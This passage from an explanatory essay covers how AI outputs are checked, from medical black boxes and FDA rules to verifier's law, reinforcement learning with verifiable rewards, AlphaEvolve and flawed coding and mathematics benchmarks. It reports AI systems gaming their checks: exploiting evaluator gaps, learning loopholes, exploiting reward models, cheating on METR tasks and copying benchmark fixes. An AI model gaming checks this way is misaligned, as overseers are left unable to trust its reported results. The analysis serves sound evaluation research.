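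Biologists who can't check every prediction can still check the ones they care about most. For example, a company that plans to spend years on a drug can pay for an experiment on the protein it targets. A coastal town has no way to check a hurricane forecast in advance, so it depends much more on the model's past accuracy.

### Opaque leads

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede argues that a neural network's opacity often does no harm, because scientists use its output to decide what to investigate and then justify their conclusions by other means.

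One of his examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot, its signature, from geometric measurements. Its predictions were right more often than chance would explain, which suggested that the signature and the geometry were connected, and further analysis showed that three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians turned this into a conjecture, found counterexamples to it, and proved a corrected version with a proof that doesn't depend on trusting the network.

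Another example is a network that predicted the locations of aftershocks from large earthquakes much better than a standard physical criterion. Its designers then found that a few known measures of stress reproduced most of the pattern in its predictions. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers predicted aftershocks about as well as the network, which had 13,451. Researchers learned from the network what to look for, and then no longer needed it.

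Duede's argument is convincing where a later test exists and is affordable. Baricitinib, the drug in Durán's table, was a lead that could be tested in this way. An AI system proposed it in early 2020, and it was then tested in RECOVERY, a trial with more than 8,000 patients. Of those who received it, 12% died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who didn't. The argument doesn't cover hurricane forecasts, because people have to act before the forecasts can be tested.

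### London and Rudin on medical decisions

Doctors also have to act before they know the outcome. The philosopher Alex London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that they should value demonstrated accuracy over explanation. He points out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood.

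London adds that plausible explanations have often misled doctors. In the 1980s, for example, many gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning that such heartbeats lead to sudden death. A randomised trial found that more patients died with the drugs than without them. London would limit each AI system to tasks for which its accuracy has good empirical support.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes black boxes in high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that they often aren't more accurate at all, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin and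 her colleagues found a model about as accurate that predicts an arrest within two years in only three cases:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- a person of any age with more than three previous offences

Such a model lets a defendant notice if the court has counted his offences wrongly, which is much harder with a secret formula.

Rudin also rejects explanations that developers add afterwards. These often come from a second, simpler model that, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) puts it, "mimics" the results of the black box. The simpler model gives a wrong account of any case where its results differ from the black box's, and if they never differed, nobody would need the black box.

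London and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because their arguments conflict only when the black box is more accurate. If an interpretable model is equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box. Suppose the black box diagnoses 95% of 1,000 patients correctly and an interpretable model diagnoses 92%. The interpretable model makes 80 errors instead of 50, so it is the better choice only if being able to read it helps doctors catch more than 30 additional errors, after subtracting the correct diagnoses they wrongly overrule. The experiments on explanations described earlier give little reason to expect this when doctors judge one case at a time.

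Interpretability is more likely to help before anyone uses the model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A program that produced readable rules learned that asthma lowered the risk. That was true in the data, because hospitals gave asthmatics intensive care and most of them recovered. But a hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that kept them alive. The researchers rejected a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

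London can answer that the programs had been tested on the wrong task. They predicted deaths under existing care, whereas the hospital needed to know who would be safe at home. That is correct, but the programs would have passed the usual test on new records from the same hospitals. A randomised trial could have exposed the problem, at some risk to the asthmatics in it. The readable rule made the problem visible without that risk. This is Rudin's best example, and it supports examining the source rather than each answer.

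Even good evidence of reliability may not tell a doctor what to do when she disagrees with the program. A reliabilist would tell her to defer to whichever of them is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that this rule can't yet settle most disagreements, because few experts are willing to say that the programs are better than doctors overall. Average accuracy may also be the wrong comparison, since the doctor may have seen something that isn't in the patient's record.

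Often the most important track record is that of the doctor and the program together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes counting a team's success as one more indicator of reliability. Grote and colleagues say that researchers should ideally run randomised trials to find out whether a program improves clinicians' decisions, although these are harder to design than drug trials.

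### The FDA's independent-review criterion

American law gives some weight to both positions. Software for diagnosing or treating patients normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
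3. It supports or provides recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software when they treat an individual patient.

The FDA explains the last condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Developers should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also show the patient information it used and point out anything missing. This condition is hard to meet for urgent decisions, because a doctor with only minutes to act may have no time to review this information.

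The 2026 revision is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic and shows the patient's kidney function next to the guideline it applied. A doctor can review that in a minute. If a neural network recommends the same dose after combining 500 items from the record, the developer can describe the network's training and accuracy. That description helps the doctor judge the source, which is what London recommends, but it doesn't show her why this patient should get less.

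Software that fails the fourth condition can still be sold, but it must first go through the FDA's ordinary process for devices. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. So the law lets reliability replace independent review if a regulator looks at the evidence first. That evidence can be fairly thin. Most of these devices reached the market because their makers showed they were about as safe and effective as an existing device, often without a trial to test whether patients did better.

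The exemption depends on what a doctor is *able* to review. None of the four conditions requires her to review it, and a busy doctor may accept a recommendation without reading the explanation beside it.

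## When outputs are made to pass the check

Developers usually test a medical program after building it, but companies that train language models now often make the check part of the training. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and the training makes answers like those that passed more likely. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but a model can also learn to exploit any mistake in the check.

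### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed what he called verifier's law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". Wei breaks ease of verification down into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
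2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions from worse to better.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly test whether the small hexagons fit without overlapping, and can rank the solutions by the size of the outer hexagon. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. A new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, is at the other extreme because it takes seconds to propose and years to test.

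People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Once somebody has written an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for a program, each later check takes almost no effort.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar claim in *Verifiability* (November 2025). He writes that in the 1980s, the best way to predict whether computers would take over a task was to ask whether somebody could write down its rules. Now, he argues, the best way is to ask whether an AI system can practise the task. To practise, the system must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts and be rewarded automatically. For other tasks, developers have to hope that skills carry over from tasks the system can practise, or rely on weaker methods such as imitation.

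Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few to compare with. The words "possible to solve" also make the law hard to refute, since a defender can say of any unsolved problem that it isn't possible to solve yet.

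Factoring RSA-2048 shows why the fifth condition matters. The problem meets the first four about as well as any problem could, but a guess that misses the true factor by 2 fails as completely as one that misses by a trillion, so a failed guess gives no indication of what to try next.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The law is based on a training method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it used to train a model called R1-Zero:

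1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question whose answer is known.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward for a correct result. It also gives a reward for following the required format.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
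4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how far one step can change the model.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, as would happen with RSA-2048, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

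R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, which produced about 5.3 million attempts to check. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 44 years.

The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. An attempt that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning, so the training doesn't directly teach the model to reason correctly.

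### AlphaEvolve

A checker can also guide a search without any training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an "evolutionary" system of the same name from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores a solution. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. The system can work even if most of the proposed changes are wrong, because the evaluator filters them out.

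Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. In its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company also credits the system with a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

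Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team needed only a day or two for each, often without being experts in the field.

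The results depended heavily on the evaluator. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touched. Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting the pairs that touched, and the search was faster and more successful. With a count, moving two cylinders closer together would not have improved the score until they touched.

They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited gaps in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some of these gaps came from testing a condition at a limited number of points. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

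A finite test is also not enough to establish a formula for every size. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve's evaluator tried each construction on many large prime numbers. The results suggested a pattern but could not prove it. In one three-dimensional case, a second AI system wrote a proof and a third translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

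It is unclear how much human work a good evaluator requires. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, whereas *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The estimates may differ because writing an evaluator that runs takes less time than finding one that rewards what the user wants.

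Novikov and colleagues accept that the need for automatic evaluation rules out problems that require manual experiments. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) adds that clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack a reliable evaluator that takes few resources to run. Many valuable questions are in those fields.

### Bitcoin's puzzles

Verifier's law is about what AI can easily learn to do, which may not be worth doing. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes maximising the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure that time to the second, but viewers may wish they had watched less.

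The cryptocurrency Bitcoin is a more extreme case because its puzzles were designed to be easy to check and have no other purpose. To add a batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record, a computer called a miner must find a number that, combined with the batch and put through a hash function, gives a result below a target. Since nobody can control the result, the only known method is to try one number after another. In 2025, finding a number that worked took more than 10^23 attempts per batch, but anyone could check it almost instantly.

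The winning number is useful only inside Bitcoin. It shows that somebody has done a lot of computation, and anyone who wanted to rewrite the record would have to do as much again. It doesn't help with the next puzzle. Someone who receives it is spared an enormous amount of work, but nobody would have wanted that work done for its own sake.

Inventors have tried to replace these puzzles with *useful proof of work*, but a cryptocurrency puzzle has to be new every time, adjustable in difficulty and equally unfamiliar to every miner. Factoring numbers that people submit fails the last condition, because whoever made a number by multiplying two primes already knows its factors.

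Miners of Primecoin, launched in 2013, search for chains of primes in which each is, for example, one more than twice the previous one, as in 2, 5, 11, 23, 47. These chains are easy to check and mathematically meaningful, but few people need a steady supply of them. In 2025 Ilan Komargodski, Itamar Schen and Omri Weinstein proposed using matrix multiplication, which AI systems do all the time. Miners could choose their own matrices, so the same computation might both run a language model and earn cryptocurrency. But the proof would show only that a miner had multiplied some matrices, whether or not anyone wanted the result. A miner with no customers could earn cryptocurrency by multiplying random ones.

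### Do the gains spread to tasks that are hard to check?

The limits of checking would matter less if training on checkable tasks also made models better at everything else. But DeepSeek's 2025 model R1-Zero was limited in writing and answering general questions, even though it became very good at mathematics and programming. To produce the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added other training data and a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer.

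Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this more carefully. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, some on mathematics and others on open-ended chat. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model that was not given the correct answer. The last two columns of the table show how often a language model judge rated the model's chat answers above those of an older system.

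| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Hard mathematics (AIME) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

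The copy that trained only on checked mathematics became better at programming and much better at chat, but it stayed far behind the copy that trained on chat. More checkable data is unlikely to close the gap, since another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two chat tests.

More surprisingly, the copy trained on chat, without being given any correct answers, did almost as well on the mathematics problems in MATH500 as the copy trained with a checker, and was clearly behind only on the hardest problems. So at this scale, most of the gain did not require an exact check, even though one was available.

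There are two reasons for caution. First, the chat scores came from a language model that may score the same features highly as the reward model does, so training on the reward model could partly amount to learning how to raise the chat scores. Yin and colleagues found that the gap remained when they adjusted for length and formatting, but the two models could share other biases. Second, they trained for only 60 rounds. DeepSeek, which trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, chose not to use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

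### How selection magnifies a verifier's errors

Exploitation is a problem because both search and training keep whatever passes the check. As with the oracle's spaceships, if 1% of the candidates are right and the verifier passes all of them and 1% of the wrong ones, about half of what passes is wrong.

In general, if a share p of candidates is right and the verifier accepts a share a of the wrong ones, the share of accepted outputs that is wrong is

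(1 − p)a / (p + (1 − p)a).

| Candidates that are right | Accepted outputs that are wrong, if a = 1% | Accepted outputs that are wrong, if a = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones. Generating more candidates doesn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on their number.

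Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming tasks. They had models write at least 200 solutions per task, accepted those that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

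In a study that penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when generating programs was free. This is because the problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hard ones. Suppose half of a model's tasks are easy, with a 1 in 2 chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Suppose also that the tests pass 1% of wrong programs. Most of the easy tasks are done after a few attempts, and 99% of the programs accepted for them are right. On a hard task, it takes about 90 attempts on average for a program to pass, and ten times out of eleven that program is wrong. If a right program gains the user 100 points and a wrong one loses 500, the user should give up long before then.

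The models in this experiment are old, and current ones would solve most of these tasks on the first attempt. But the arithmetic applies to any model on problems it rarely solves. Proof checkers such as Lean's kernel are an exception, because they almost never accept an invalid proof. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a verifier whose only errors are false rejections is much less of a problem, since the user can keep generating candidates until a correct one passes.

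Training can do more harm than filtering because it changes which candidates the model produces. The earlier analysis of a check's value assumed that the source doesn't adapt its outputs to the verifier, which isn't true here.

How badly a check fails depends on the kind of error it makes. If a verifier passes 1% of wrong answers at random, right answers still pass 100 times as often and no type of wrong answer does better than another, so training continues to favour right answers. If the 1% are instead answers that use a particular loophole, they pass every time and earn the same reward as right answers. The loophole may also be easier to learn, if it works on every question while each right answer takes a new solution.

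Suppose that at first 1% of answers are right, another 1% are wrong but pass the check through a loophole, and the rest fail. Each round of training doubles the ratio of right answers to failing ones and triples the ratio of loophole answers to failing ones. After five rounds, 74% of answers pass, but only about 9% are right, so 88% of the answers that pass are wrong. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would think the training was going very well.

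### Checks that misjudged outputs

Companies use the same kinds of checks to report how good their models are, and in 2026 several of these checks turned out to be unreliable.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 faults reported in real Python projects. The model has to repair the code, and its repair counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. Three engineers had reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks in a new audit had serious flaws:

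- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and also checked for features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that one of its models often failed, and faulty tests are naturally common among those. The figure represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model could not pass any of the 82 honestly, its highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so the apparent slowdown in progress may have been mostly a limit of the test.

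Some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting called edit_only that wasn't clearly specified in the task, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions from memory. Their repairs may have been correct, but passing the tests did not show that they could repair code they hadn't been trained on.

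OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Later that year it withdrew that recommendation too, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An independent audit of all the tasks, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15–24% as unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the fixes from the projects' version history.

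The same thing happened in mathematics, where checking seems simplest. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Like the misstated theorems in collections of Lean problems, these errors were in the specification, so comparing answers with the key more carefully would not have revealed them.

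A check can also go wrong because people disagree about what counts as passing. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this length the model's *time horizon*. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

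An example shows how scoring can have such a large effect. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 long tasks but cheats on 20 of the 60. If the testers count the cheating as success, the model's success rate is 60%, so its horizon is longer than these tasks. If they count it as failure, the rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter. If they leave out the 20 attempts, the rate is 50%. The automatic check's results are the same in all three cases, so people have to decide what they meant to measure.

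Such errors do more damage when developers use the check for training. A model trained on SWE-bench's narrow tests would lose reward for correct repairs and gain it for guessing the maintainers' function names.

### Learned judges, rubrics and held-out tests

For tasks that no program can check, the usual substitute is a learned judge, such as a reward model. The experiment by Yin and colleagues is evidence that this works well over a short training run, and that the judge doesn't have to be large. Reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters produced about the same Arena-Hard scores (80.3% and 81.3%) as one with 8 billion (79.4%), but lower AlpacaEval scores (about 54%, compared with 61.2%).

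In longer training runs, developers have to limit how much the model can adapt to the judge. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek used its preference-based reward only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using it for more steps led the model to exploit it. This fits the finding that preference training can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive. The problem occurs even in searches that use little compute, since some of the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited were in evaluators that relied on a weak language model's answers.

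*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains the judge to recognise expert writing, to make the judge harder to fool, and adds simple programs that check surface features of the text. Eventually the judge could no longer tell human writing from the model's. The model might have learned to write like an expert, or it might only have found weaknesses in the judge. Somebody other than the judge has to read the text to find out which.

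Another approach is to break quality down into a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria that a language model marks one by one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) is one of a growing number of papers that use rubrics as rewards where there is no verifier. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, three for asking about other symptoms and two for plain language. People can inspect these criteria and argue about them, which they can't do with a single score from a neural network.

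Rubrics have the same two weaknesses as tests for code. An answer can meet every criterion and still contain dangerous advice that the rubric's author didn't foresee, or it can be excellent in a way that earns no points. Judges also make mistakes. If a judge misjudges each of ten criteria 5% of the time, independently, it will make at least one mistake on about 40% of answers. Random mistakes like these mostly average out over many answers, but if the judge always gives the point for plain language to short sentences, the model will learn to write short sentences.

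Developers can combine exact checks with learned ones. Yin and colleagues trained a model on equal parts mathematics and chat. Using a checker instead of a reward model for the mathematics raised the model's MATH500 score from 78.6% to 81.0% and its AIME score from 12.9% to 14.1%, but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 54.0% to 46.5%.

The most direct protection is a *held-out test*, a second check that isn't used in training or search. If the score on the first check rises but the score on the second doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the first. A second check can also filter out bad outputs that the first one accepts, as long as it doesn't miss the same errors.

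Stroebl and colleagues could measure the false passes in their experiment only because the larger set of tests was hidden. If the ordinary tests had been both the filter and the final measure, every accepted program would have counted as correct. The researchers had to assume that any program passing the larger set was correct, so the true number of errors may be higher than they found. Hiding the tests is not always enough. Models did not see the SWE-bench Verified tests while working on the tasks, but the original repairs had been public on the internet for years.
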